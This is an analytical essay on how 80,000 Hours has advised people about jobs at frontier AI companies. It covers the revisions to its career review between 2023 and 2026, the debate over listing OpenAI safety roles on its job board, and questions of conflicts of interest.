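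She also described how a real safety job could turn into something else without anyone ordering the change. The line between safety and capabilities is often unclear, and a junior engineer can't refuse many borderline tasks before the company loses patience. Employees then start asking whether a task could ever help safety instead of how much it is likely to help. A friend of hers had thought hard about the ethics of working at OpenAI and concluded that the work was good, but a few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. If that is common, even honest current employees can't reliably tell an outsider what kind of job they have.

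Even if Arnold's 60% is the chance that a safety job is really relabelled capabilities work, the job might still be worth taking. Suppose a genuine safety job does 4 points of good and a relabelled one does 2 points of harm. With a 40% chance that the job is genuine, taking it does 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 points of good on average. If the relabelled job does 4 points of harm, the average is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8. People who agree on the chance that a job is relabelled could therefore disagree about whether to list it, depending on how harmful they think capabilities work is. The job also has to do more good than the applicant's alternatives, many of which could easily beat a gain of 0.4 points.

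Another reader compared the listings to advertising a job as an environmental manager at the oil company BP. The manager might prevent spills, but cleaner operations would also improve BP's reputation and help it avoid regulation. Similarly, research that makes today's models behave better helps sell them and may make strict laws seem less necessary. Someone else replied that the BP advert wasn't obviously absurd, and that in both cases it was unclear whether the good outweighed the harm. The comparison fits research on current models fairly well but fits security work badly, because protecting a model from theft does little to reassure the public that it is safe to use.

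### What would have changed their minds

Barnes said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote the team's goal to focus less on safety. He also said he would become less enthusiastic about Alignment Science if its research didn't match its description. These tests are useful because anyone can apply them with public information, and they cover what a team does as well as what OpenAI says about it.

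However, OpenAI's superalignment team would have passed Barnes's tests. It published research within five months on the problem it had announced, and its goal was among the most safety-focused of any team in the industry. OpenAI refused its requests for computing power and disbanded it before it was a year old. The tests would not have warned an applicant in early 2024, because they can identify a team that isn't really doing safety research, but not one that is doing it without the company's support.

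Publication is also an unreliable measure. Work on RLHF would easily have passed, yet Habryka blamed it for speeding up the whole industry. A team that tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities may put its most important findings in reports the public never sees. A year is also a long time for people to keep accepting jobs on a team that has stopped doing what it was set up to do.

Arnold wanted evidence about OpenAI's leaders, in the form of sacrifices that a company wouldn't make if it only wanted to appear safe. He would have reconsidered his view of OpenAI if Altman had really left. An apology from Altman, a new superalignment team or a promise to take part in safety tests wouldn't have counted for much, because Arnold expected OpenAI to do the minimum needed to look good.

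He would also have given some weight to clear statements from Brockman, other senior managers or new directors if they showed that they understood what OpenAI had done wrong and acted to hold Altman accountable, and themselves where necessary. They would also have to take existential risk seriously at a technical level, say what would make them change their plans for building larger models, and make those criteria part of how the whole company made decisions. Even then, he promised only to reconsider OpenAI. He knew that 80,000 Hours had no real bargaining power over the company, but he set out the conditions to show readers he was being fair, and in case he had misjudged OpenAI.

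Arnold's conditions would have caught the problem that Barnes's tests missed, since they concern whether leaders will back safety work when it is expensive. But they are little help in judging a particular job. A company could fail all of them and still employ a security team that keeps its models from being stolen, so I would use Barnes's approach for security jobs. Safety researchers depend on managers for computing power and permission to publish, so applicants for those jobs need both kinds of evidence. In July 2024, the evidence about OpenAI's leaders was bad.

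### The teams Barnes was counting on

Within weeks, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April 2024, said that of about 30 people who had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 were left by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought the others had given up one by one. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and Collin Burns.

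Kokotajlo's count covers people in several parts of the company, so it doesn't show how many left Alignment Science, Preparedness or Safety Systems. He also said that some members of the old superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, which supports Barnes's belief that real safety research was continuing. But he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. If he is right, Barnes's main test becomes harder to use, since a team might publish little because it had stopped doing safety research or because other departments were holding its papers back.

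OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Both steps fell far short of what Arnold had asked for.

On the evidence up to August 2024, Arnold was right about OpenAI's promises and Barnes was right that some of the jobs were real. The superalignment team did the research it was hired to do, and several of its members continued similar work after OpenAI disbanded it, but they couldn't count on the resources OpenAI had advertised. Barnes had allowed for this, but an applicant who read only the team's description would not have known.

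The 2024 departures can't show whether the three teams later met Barnes's standards. His one-year test fell due in July 2025, and judging the teams fairly would require each team's publications and stated goals since then, along with some evidence of how much computing power it received. 80,000 Hours was still listing jobs at OpenAI in November 2026, so its staff thought some of the company's safety and security work was worth joining, but Arnold was disputing their beliefs about the teams.

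## How has the advice changed since 2023?

In the summer of 2024, while Barnes was cutting back the job board's OpenAI listings, his colleagues were rewriting the career review. In the new version, 80,000 Hours warned readers off many more jobs and expressed less trust in the companies. It kept its overall recommendation, "it's complicated", and still thinks some of these jobs are among the best a person can take.

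### The versions

Benjamin Hilton wrote the first version, published in June 2023. Its title on the EA Forum was a question about whether to work at a leading AI lab, "including in non-safety roles". Hilton answered that some people should.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, as it stood on 9 May 2024, gives the same advice as the earlier version in nearly the same text, with "lab" changed to "company" in most places. Staff probably used search-and-replace, because one sentence began with a lower-case "companies" and "lab" remained in several places. The new word suits businesses that sell AI products. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI the following week, so these edits weren't a response to their departure.

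Arden Koehler rewrote the review, and 80,000 Hours published her version in August 2024. Staff later made a few small edits. The edited text was online in March 2026 and was still the same on 2 September.

The table compares the versions. AI Lab Watch, which it mentions, is a website that scores AI companies on their public behaviour on safety.

| | June 2023 and May 2024 | August 2024 | March and September 2026 |
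|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "It's complicated": the best option for some readers, but some roles may be very harmful for some people | "It's complicated": the best option for some readers, but some roles may be extremely harmful | Unchanged |
| Drawbacks, in order | Competition for jobs; contributing to harmful AI; stress and frustration | Contributing to or accelerating AI that could cause extreme harm; money and social pressure that cloud judgement; stress | Unchanged |
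| Non-safety roles | Many capabilities roles are harmless or useful, especially junior ones; avoid certain technical and commercial jobs unless the company is a force for good | Avoid the vast majority unless the company is a force for good | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | Seems reasonably inclined towards safety | Acknowledges the risks, but recent events raise concerns; second on AI Lab Watch | Adds its attempt to end its nonprofit's direct control |
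| Anthropic | Seems reasonably inclined towards safety | Acknowledges the risks; first on AI Lab Watch | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | Seems reasonably inclined towards safety | Acknowledges the risks to some extent; third on AI Lab Watch | Unchanged |
| Meta | Worth considering, but a worse choice for most readers | Doesn't acknowledge the risks; far behind on AI Lab Watch | Unchanged |
| Alternatives | A PhD, other large technology companies, startups | Government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits, university groups, companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier | The same, with new names for the US and UK institutes |

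### More jobs to avoid

The largest substantive change is in the advice on jobs outside safety. In the first version, 80,000 Hours said that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles would do no harm and might do some good. It guessed that recommending potentially harmful capabilities roles to some people was right, but said it could easily change its mind.

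The 2023 advice named some jobs that readers should refuse unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. These included marketing, fundraising, improving hardware and making the training of very large models more efficient. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours kept that test but applied it to almost every job outside safety, including design, sales, human resources and most operations work. Since then, readers have had to start by assuming that a job is a bad idea unless it is aimed at reducing risk, whereas in 2023 they could consider any job that wasn't one of the exceptions.

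In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised that junior staff probably have little effect, good or bad, and that a junior job improving ChatGPT at OpenAI, for example, would provide excellent career capital. A year later, it advised against taking such a job unless the applicant trusted the company's leaders. The rewritten advice also added a warning against taking harmful jobs to build career capital.

The order of the argument also changed. The first version opened with career capital, then covered the harm of advancing capabilities before turning to jobs that reduce risk. Koehler put safety, governance and security jobs first.

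Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had attacked the old position on 80,000 Hours' podcast. He thought it was reasonable to take a safety job at a company after checking that the work was legitimate. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for people who share his worries to build more powerful AI at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital or influence. Yonatan Cale quoted him in a comment on 80,000 Hours' post announcing the rewrite. The rewrite brought 80,000 Hours much closer to Mowshowitz's view, although it still allows exceptions that he would reject.

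80,000 Hours dropped a useful caveat when it rewrote the advice. In 2023, it called the distinction between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy" and admitted a poor record of predicting which research would turn out to help safety. In the rewrite, it said only that people disagree about which alignment research has reduced risk. The caveat would be more useful now than it was in 2023, because the advice depends much more on telling the two kinds of work apart.

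One reader, Cale, warned that much of the work done by teams with "safety" in their name could reasonably count as capabilities work, and told applicants to check the specific project. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all good safety work makes models more capable in some sense. An honest model, for example, is also more useful to customers. He suggested asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety.

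Cale proposed keeping results private, especially from the frontier AI companies. Nanda thought that was unworkable, because safety research only matters if the companies use it, and researchers learn from seeing it used in real products. Nanda's question is the better one for an applicant to ask, since Cale's approach would keep good techniques out of the models that most need them. But the question is hard to answer before starting the job.

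### Less trust in the companies

In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might all be managing to balance progress and caution, and it declined to recommend one over another. It also believed the leading companies were becoming more concerned about AI risk, which made it less worried that new employees would absorb their colleagues' views.

By August 2024, 80,000 Hours described the companies as "at least somewhat concerned", and concluded only that recruits were unlikely to reverse their views completely. It listed the effect of money and social pressure on a person's judgement as the second drawback, and dropped competition for jobs, which had been at the top of the list. The change was sensible because a bad job at one of these companies could do serious harm, while a failed application takes up some of an applicant's time.

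80,000 Hours also replaced one of its three main arguments for working at a frontier AI company. The first version listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage. The rewrite lists high pay and prestige instead, and mentions influence over a company's culture only as a possible bonus.

Two commenters doubted that influence was even a bonus. Yanni Kyriacos had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23. The manager was fired, but he called reporting her the hardest thing he had ever done and quit straight afterwards. Another commenter, huw, had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, and described intimidating meetings and being refused a promotion, possibly in retaliation. He thought this sort of influence works only for people with a very strong will who make it one of their main goals.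 Neither case involved an AI company, but they suggest that someone who joins for other reasons may find it much harder to speak up than they expected.

In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours also rejected the replaceability argument for the first time. One reader, JackM, thought it did so too quickly. He replied that someone who cared about safety might do the work differently from the runner-up, for example by cooperating more with the safety team or raising concerns with managers. If those effects were large enough, he wrote, effective altruists should apply even for jobs that speed up AI, especially at the less reliable companies. His argument depends on the kind of inside influence that 80,000 Hours had just downgraded.

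### The reasons 80,000 Hours gave

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said that events since June 2023 had made it more concerned about working for frontier AI companies, and that it also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take jobs there. The events it described in the review were Altman's dismissal and return, and the loss of the superalignment team. On its website it said only that the update reflected "more recent developments and thinking", so people who read the review there didn't see the more candid explanation.

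80,000 Hours didn't say whether its critics had influenced it. Arnold's post can't have prompted the decision, because he published it in July and 80,000 Hours had decided on an update in May. Ellen's complaints came early enough to have influenced the decision.

The review was slower to change than the job board. Barnes said in early July that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and the job board linked to the review. Unless staff had edited the review since May, users who followed the link would have read that OpenAI seemed reasonably inclined towards safety.

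### Alternatives

The first version of the review gave few alternatives to working at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggested a PhD, and said startups and large technology companies such as Apple, Amazon and Nvidia were worth considering, although probably worse for most readers. In 2024 it added a section on government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and universities. It also moved Apple, Amazon and Nvidia to a footnote, which said many of the review's considerations applied to them too.

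80,000 Hours said there were many more options outside the companies than there used to be. That is partly right, since the British government set up its AI institute only in November 2023. But RAND and the university research groups already existed, so the longer list of options also reflects a greater willingness to recommend jobs outside the companies.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended having enough savings to live on for at least 6 to 12 months. In the rewrite, it told employees to be financially ready to quit but no longer gave a figure.

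### What stayed the same

In both versions, 80,000 Hours said that working at one of these companies was the best option for some people, and that some jobs there were among the most useful in the world. It made the same case for having a responsible company at the frontier, and gave the same warning that speeding up AI development leaves less time for safety work. It still told employees to stay in touch with people outside the company who worry about AI risk, and to be ready to leave.

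Some of the differences are mostly in tone. For instance, "very harmful for some people" became "extremely harmful". The list of advantages began with "many roles" in 2023 and "some roles" in 2024, but this doesn't prove that 80,000 Hours thought there were fewer good jobs, because it still wrote in the summary above the list that many roles could be highly impactful.

A commenter, Pivocajs, thought the unchanged verdict was a mistake. He wrote that people who consider themselves smart and moral could easily read the summary as permission to join, when most of them would probably give in to the bad incentives. He suggested saying "it's complicated, but err on the side of not joining", or stating that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend the companies to 95% of the people who could get a job there.

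His first suggestion would have been an improvement. Since 2024, the advice on most jobs at these companies has been not to take them without unusual confidence in the company. The advice is complicated only for safety roles. The 95% figure is harder to defend, since he gave no evidence for it and said any fair qualifier would do.

### What has dated

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours still described the industry "as of summer 2024". It named Meta among the four leaders and xAI among the contenders, and it gave AI Lab Watch's scores "at the time of this writing". It still called Yann LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, although he had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving.

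Staff had added a note to the page on OpenAI's legal struggle over its nonprofit, which they described as continuing into 2025, and links to newer podcast episodes. They had also linked to the post in which Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic, and must have done so after he published it on 3 November 2025. They revised their review of careers in China-related AI safety in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' archive.

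In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still wrote that the companies might build very powerful general AI "potentially in the next few decades", the same phrase it had used in 2023, although elsewhere it had treated about five years as plausible since 2025. The old forecast matters more than the old company names, which do little damage because applicants can easily look up who leads the industry.

A shorter forecast for transformative AI weakens the case for a non-safety job at a frontier AI company. Work that brings transformative AI one month closer uses up about 1.7% of the remaining time if it is five years away, compared with about 0.3% if it is 25 years away. People also have less time to use any career capital they build. The case for useful safety work gets stronger because that work is needed sooner.

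The review also predates 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, the risk that AI lets a small group gain enormous power. The archive shows that 80,000 Hours first published the profile in April 2025. The review still lists acquiring rivals, or otherwise gaining enough control to stop the release of dangerous systems, among the ways a responsible company could help. That might prevent a reckless release, but it would also give one company more power, a risk that readers need to weigh and the review doesn't discuss.

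### The 2026 book

The new edition of Benjamin Todd's career guide, *80,000 Hours*, came out in the United States in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, its new section on AI covers the risks, the chances of steering AI in a better direction, and how automation should affect people's career plans and choice of skills. The book is meant for many more people than those who might get a job at Anthropic. When Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Todd for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she asked what the book offered people who didn't expect to take an AI-focused job.

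In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd set a stricter test for working at frontier AI companies than the review's. To pass it, people need a concrete strategy that they couldn't carry out elsewhere. Someone who takes a junior safety job mainly to learn could follow the review's advice and still fail Todd's test.

His timelines help explain the difference. He told another interviewer, Jay Michaelson, that there was at least a chance that AI would transform every aspect of society within two to five years. Even so, 80,000 Hours hadn't added his test to the review by September.

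### After the resignations of September 2026

*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reported on 9 September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had left Anthropic and said that the AI race was putting humanity at risk. The latest available copy of the review dates from a week before that report and also predates the October letter in which Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave, so it can't show whether 80,000 Hours changed its advice in response to either.

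80,000 Hours modified its main page on AI careers on 17 September, but the date alone doesn't show what changed. On 25 November its podcast host published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), which gives advice for people who can't work on AI risk full time. Wiblin argued that the general public could together have an enormous effect, probably larger than that of the AI companies, because politicians are so afraid of public opinion. This advice puts more emphasis on outside pressure, but it is for different readers and doesn't settle whether a safety researcher should accept a job at Anthropic.

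The job board is better evidence of what 80,000 Hours thought by then. In November it still listed jobs at all three companies, so staff evidently hadn't accepted Bengio's conclusion.

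## How far should a job-seeker rely on a listing?

A listing on 80,000 Hours' job board makes a job at a frontier AI company worth looking into, but it is a poor reason to accept the job. 80,000 Hours would mostly agree. In the board's FAQ, it says it endorses "the role, not the organisation", and that listing one job doesn't mean it likes the employer's other jobs or overall mission. It adds that most powerful organisations do some harm, and that some are too important to the problems it focuses on for readers to rule out every job there.

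Critics think many readers will miss that distinction, and that the way the board presents its jobs makes it easy to miss.

### Approving of a job but not the employer

In the comments on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism, objected that many people would assume 80,000 Hours approves of the employers it lists, because it is known for helping people do good with their careers. He thought disclaimers could help only a little, since the assumption is correct for many employers on the board. Another commenter, calebp, worried that readers would take 80,000 Hours' approval of one OpenAI job as approval of the company's other jobs. He wrote that this inference is sensible for most of the board but wrong for OpenAI.

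Rebecca, another commenter, doubted that 80,000 Hours could avoid judging the company. She argued that if it recommends a job to strangers, it must believe the company is run well enough for a newcomer to do the job properly. Her point applies much more to safety researchers, who depend on managers for computing power, than to security engineers. When 80,000 Hours lists a safety research job, it is therefore vouching for the employer to some extent, whatever it writes in the FAQ.

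The board's tagline describes the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. In 2025 a commenter on the announcement of 80,000 Hours' video channel argued that this wording leads people to expect a listed job to do good by default. The commenter said that someone who finds prison work deplorable would lack integrity if they advertised prison guard jobs as a handpicked way to advance social justice. The comparison doesn't fit how the board's staff see their work, since they don't list jobs they consider harmful. But the tagline is still a stronger claim than the FAQ's, which is only that a listed job "may be among the best opportunities" for some readers.

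80,000 Hours is also unclear elsewhere about whether it recommends Anthropic or condemns it. On its main website, it files its material on Anthropic under "Top-recommended organisations". That label may be out of date, because on the job board's Anthropic page 80,000 Hours accuses the frontier companies of "gambling with our future" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Yet the same page begins with the flattering description of Anthropic that Ellen complained about in February 2024.

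### How readers understand the board

Cotton-Barratt suggested settling the argument with a survey of the board's users. If fewer than 10% thought 80,000 Hours was endorsing the employers, he would be surprised but would think better of the board's approach. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

The closest evidence is a Twitter poll that Yonatan Cale ran before September 2023. He asked effective altruists whether they knew that the job board included some jobs mainly for career capital, with no way to tell which, and whether this mattered. Of the 140 votes, 55% were from people who hadn't known and thought it important. The other three answers received about 15% each, so roughly 70% of voters hadn't known.

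At that time, a large heading on the board explained that some jobs were there to build career capital. The poll therefore suggests that people can miss even a prominent explanation. It is weak evidence, though, since some voters may never have used the board, and Cale asked about the purpose of the jobs rather than approval of the employers. Staff later made changes that mostly satisfied him, but when he looked again in August 2026, he thought the board was misleading once more.

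Jeff Kaufman, who defended the job board in 2024, said he would change his mind if many readers turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers and assumed that anyone who took a listed job would do a lot of good. The audience probably includes more such readers since 80,000 Hours began making videos. Soon after its first long film came out in 2025, an academic followed the film's links to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The link to the career review was much less obvious. The academic assumed that 1% of viewers might consider changing career, which would be about 51,000 people if each of the film's 5.1 million views came from a different person. The 1% is a guess, but even a tenth as many people would be a lot of newcomers.

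### Stronger warnings

80,000 Hours has mainly responded by rewriting the notes that accompany the listings. In early July 2024 it noted only that OpenAI was in the news for matters "relating to their safety work". Peter Barnett, a commenter, thought this gave far too positive an impression if it meant that many of OpenAI's safety staff had left. Barnes said he had neglected to update the note, called that his mistake, and changed it the next day to wording close to what Barnett had proposed.

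| Version | What 80,000 Hours told readers about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | It is a leading company with teams working on alignment, policy and security, and its safety work is in the news |
| 5 July 2024 | We recommend specific jobs there, but not necessarily the others |
| 8 August 2024 | We post specific jobs there, but don't necessarily recommend the others; read about the concerns over doing harm and over its treatment of staff |
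| Later company page | We are concerned about its safety record and recommend almost none of its jobs; consider contacting us if you get an offer |

In August Barnes replaced "recommend" with "post" for the listed jobs. He also replaced "leading" with "frontier", which Arnold had suggested because it gave the company less status. For all three companies, he changed a link about "considerations" to one about "concerns about doing harm". He didn't adopt Arnold's proposal to tell applicants to judge for themselves whether a particular job would do more good than harm.

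Barnes kept the notes short so that people would read them. Linda Linsefors had looked for the July version and couldn't find it, and she thought a warning should be obvious to anyone skimming the page. Neel Nanda welcomed the August version, in which Barnes linked to an article about OpenAI's restrictions on what staff could tell regulators. Nanda would have linked to one about the company's threats to take back shares its staff had already earned, which he thought was more relevant to someone deciding whether to join. He based this on what he would warn a friend about, and a job-seeker could usefully ask anyone who knows the company what they would warn a friend about.

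Elizabeth, who had argued against listing the jobs, thought no wording would solve the problem. In her view, a warning could even make a job look more valuable, because readers would wonder why else 80,000 Hours would list something so dangerous. That may have been true of the vague 2024 notes, but it is less convincing for the later note, in which 80,000 Hours says plainly that it recommends almost no jobs at OpenAI.

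### Separate sections, compulsory reading or removal

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the job board into two sections, one with only employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to help succeed and a broader one with any job that might do good. If 80,000 Hours wanted only the broader list, he thought it should remove its name from the list and move it to another website. Kaufman suggested a variant that would hide the more doubtful jobs until the reader clicked to see more, to be used if many readers turned out to be newcomers.

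Oliver Habryka was wary of assuming that readers were unsophisticated. He wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend the jobs it judged most useful, including any that were embarrassing or hard to explain, and to be frank about their drawbacks. He still liked the idea of dividing the job board into sections, because he wanted it to give an accurate impression at a glance as well as on a close reading. I think separate sections would help more than another rewritten note, since people who skim would see the difference. But 80,000 Hours would have to say publicly which companies it was happy to help, and Anthropic would be an awkward case.

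Cale thought correcting readers' expectations with disclaimers was pointless, and that 80,000 Hours should list only the high-impact jobs readers expected. When he had raised this before, staff said they couldn't score jobs separately for impact and career capital, because every job offered some of both and the two were hard to separate. Lucie Philippon wanted to remove OpenAI's logo and replace its name in the search results with something like "harmful frontier AI lab", which even Arnold thought went too far.

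The academic who had followed the video's links suggested that readers should reach these jobs through the career review, or after a short questionnaire like those given to people who want to invest in a high-risk asset. At present, 80,000 Hours offers a list of jobs to people who finish the review, but anyone can go straight to the board. One commenter in 2024 complained that nobody reads the articles where 80,000 Hours puts its caveats, although he gave no figures. A compulsory step would make the caveats harder to miss. It couldn't stop someone from applying through the company's own website, but it would remove the impression that 80,000 Hours had let them through without any check.

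In July 2024 Barnett complained that the review buried the risk of helping to build dangerous AI in a list of pros and cons. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the risk was already the second drawback listed and came up again in the third. The following month, a rewritten version of the review put the risk first.

Arnold wanted 80,000 Hours to remove all of OpenAI's listings, which would be the clearest signal. Ben Millwood, a commenter who broadly supported the existing policy, doubted that OpenAI would care, so he thought 80,000 Hours should do whatever had the best direct effects. Arnold worried more about the indirect effects, especially that mislabelled jobs would distort people's idea of what safety work is. Full removal would also have meant that readers no longer saw the security jobs.

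### Blunt ratings or public courtesy

Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency because many people rely on its judgement of other organisations. An agency that can't publish a bad rating, he argued, fails at its main task. He wrote that many people had taken seriously what effective altruists said about FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried, and that this had caused enormous harm. He therefore thought 80,000 Hours should be able to say that a job might be miserable, expose the recruit to threats and lead them to do serious harm if they were careless, but still be a good choice overall.

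Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison but defended courtesy in public. He thought society expects some politeness, so people take blunt criticism to mean something worse than it does, and small quarrels can grow. He also warned that if 80,000 Hours told recruits to treat OpenAI as a hostile workplace, OpenAI could reasonably treat 80,000 Hours as hostile in return. Recruits would then have to hide where they got their advice or risk making the workplace worse for themselves.

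Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to give its honest opinion and put up with any retaliation. He thought that keeping quiet about important facts to protect OpenAI's reputation would mean giving in to a threat, and that the company hardly deserved courtesy after threatening former staff with the loss of millions of dollars.

Cotton-Barratt and Habryka's differences shrank when they tried to write a note. Cotton-Barratt's first draft already included OpenAI's failure to give safety teams the resources it had promised, the fears of former employees and the pressure to sign non-disparagement agreements. Habryka's version added that OpenAI was causing substantial harm, and compared working there to joining a tobacco company to make its products less deadly. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't state the harm so confidently, but he accepted that the tobacco comparison might be appropriate. Habryka called Cotton-Barratt's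 revised paragraph defensible.

Shah pointed out that the revised paragraph would apply to Anthropic just as well as to OpenAI. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would keep the details about OpenAI alongside it. Shah had found a weakness in general warnings, because a rating helps people choose between companies only if it differs between them. 80,000 Hours has since become much blunter, as Habryka wanted, and in its note on OpenAI it criticises that company's own record. On its Anthropic page, however, it accuses all the frontier companies of gambling, which can't help anyone choose between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

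### Who gains from seeing the job?

In the comments, Barnes never answered Elizabeth's question about who needs the board to find OpenAI's safety research jobs. JackM thought the board's readers were the right people, because they wanted to stop OpenAI from causing a catastrophe. Arnold replied that caring about the world wasn't enough, and that job adverts tend to attract more typical applicants.

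Elizabeth and Arnold were probably right about experienced alignment researchers. The board has more to offer the security specialists Elizabeth made an exception for, and people who work near the field but not in it, such as a civil servant who doesn't know that these companies hire policy staff. It might also alert a researcher to a vacancy that is open for only a few weeks.

A listing is more useful for choosing among one company's vacancies. Suppose that 40 of OpenAI's roughly 700 vacancies would reduce risk on balance, and that 80,000 Hours lists 30 vacancies, including 24 of those 40. A vacancy picked at random would then have about a 6% chance of reducing risk, while a listed one would have an 80% chance. If misleading adverts fooled staff so often that only 15 of the 30 reduced risk, a listed vacancy would still have a 50% chance.

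These numbers are invented, but they show how a listing could be informative even if staff made many mistakes. They don't show whether a good job at OpenAI is better than one at the UK AI Security Institute, or whether a particular applicant could do the job well.

80,000 Hours encourages applicants to discuss their decision with other people, including its own advisers. The advisers may know things about a team that aren't public, but they work for the organisation that chose the listing, and they can't speak to everyone who applies for advice. Someone who recently left the team would be a more independent source, if they are free to talk.

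### Money and personal ties

Any conflict of interest at 80,000 Hours is less direct than that of financial rating agencies, which usually take payment from the companies they rate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

80,000 Hours discloses this, along with Amodei's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, in a note to its career review. But it doesn't repeat the disclosure in the passage comparing the companies, where Anthropic scores best. The note also doesn't mention that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic himself. 80,000 Hours could easily fix both problems.

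The shares have become more significant since Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.5 billion. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the size of Amodei's stake.

People also move between these organisations. Carlsmith worked at the funder from 2019 until he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown his post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both came from the funder, so their moves don't show that 80,000 Hours' own staff hope for jobs at Anthropic. The review's acknowledgements contain a more direct link, because 80,000 Hours thanks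 Shah for his feedback without mentioning that he works at Google DeepMind.

Others see such ties as a problem for effective altruism as a whole. On the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. The criticism plainly applies to 80,000 Hours, given its origins and funding. Close ties are a reason to look for bias, but they can't by themselves show that anyone changed a listing or a recommendation.

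To show that a funder influenced the job board, we would need evidence such as a message asking staff to keep a job listed, or different treatment of similar jobs that nothing else could explain. No such evidence is public. The board listed more jobs at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind in November 2026, but Anthropic may have had more suitable vacancies. The review was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI in 2024, but so was AI Lab Watch, and OpenAI had just lost its superalignment team. 80,000 Hours has also accused frontier companies of gambling with everyone's future, which a funder with ties to Anthropic is unlikely to have requested. A sceptic could reply that such criticism does Anthropic little harm as long as applicants keep coming.

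Financial bias is therefore possible but unproven. The evidence does show a different bias, towards the companies' own accounts of themselves. Staff have used Anthropic's description of its aims for years, and in 2024 Barnes judged OpenAI's jobs largely by its descriptions of its teams. Funding isn't needed to explain this bias, because the companies' accounts are the easiest to find.

### What guests say on the podcast

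80,000 Hours also interviews people who work at these companies. In 2024 Yanni Kyriacos wanted it to stop inviting OpenAI's staff, because he thought each interview made people want to work there. Calebp disagreed because he thought an invitation meant only that 80,000 Hours found the guest impressive and interesting, and he wanted to hear more OpenAI employees explain their views in public.

Rebecca replied that she would agree if 80,000 Hours hadn't changed its policy. She said it now sent guests every question in advance and let them remove any answers they regretted, which would let a company's public relations staff influence an episode. Nobody from 80,000 Hours confirmed or denied this in the discussion. If she is right, guests may speak more freely because they know they can cut a careless remark, but listeners would have no way of knowing that a guest had criticised their employer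 and then removed the criticism.

The career review recommends eight podcast episodes, four of them with people who worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind at the time. Another guest, Zvi Mowshowitz, fiercely opposes taking capabilities jobs, so the selection isn't one-sided. The interviews with employees are still a good way to learn what the work involves, but applicants shouldn't be reassured if those guests don't mention a problem.

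### Has the advice weakened outside criticism?

The academic who criticised the video's links also thought 80,000 Hours had helped weaken university research on AI safety and governance. It had promoted safety and governance jobs at the companies as a top career path, giving a "green light" to ethically motivated people who might otherwise have put up with low pay and insecure contracts at a university. Funders also lost interest in academic work, because the most exciting research seemed to be happening at the companies. As a result, universities contributed less than they could have as independent critics and advisers to governments.

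The academic gave a personal example of trust spreading from employees to their company. They had worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2020 report about making AI development trustworthy. The researchers supported whistleblower protection and independent oversight, which made the academic trust OpenAI more. Meanwhile, without the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were adding the non-disparagement terms to its contracts. The academic now expects that the report made OpenAI look more trustworthy to others too. All the OpenAI staff who worked on it have since left.

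If that account is accurate, sincere safety staff can make the outsiders who ought to be scrutinising a company less suspicious of it than they should be, even if nobody lies and the staff do useful work there. The account is one person's experience, but it describes a drawback of joining that 80,000 Hours doesn't discuss in its career review.

The claim about universities is harder to prove. Frontier AI companies pay far more than universities and have much more computing power, so they would have attracted many researchers without help from a careers website. Measuring the effect of the advice would require comparing people who followed it with similar people who never saw it, and 80,000 Hours' figures don't allow that. Still, the organisation is unusually influential among effective altruists, who probably include many of the people the academic had in mind.

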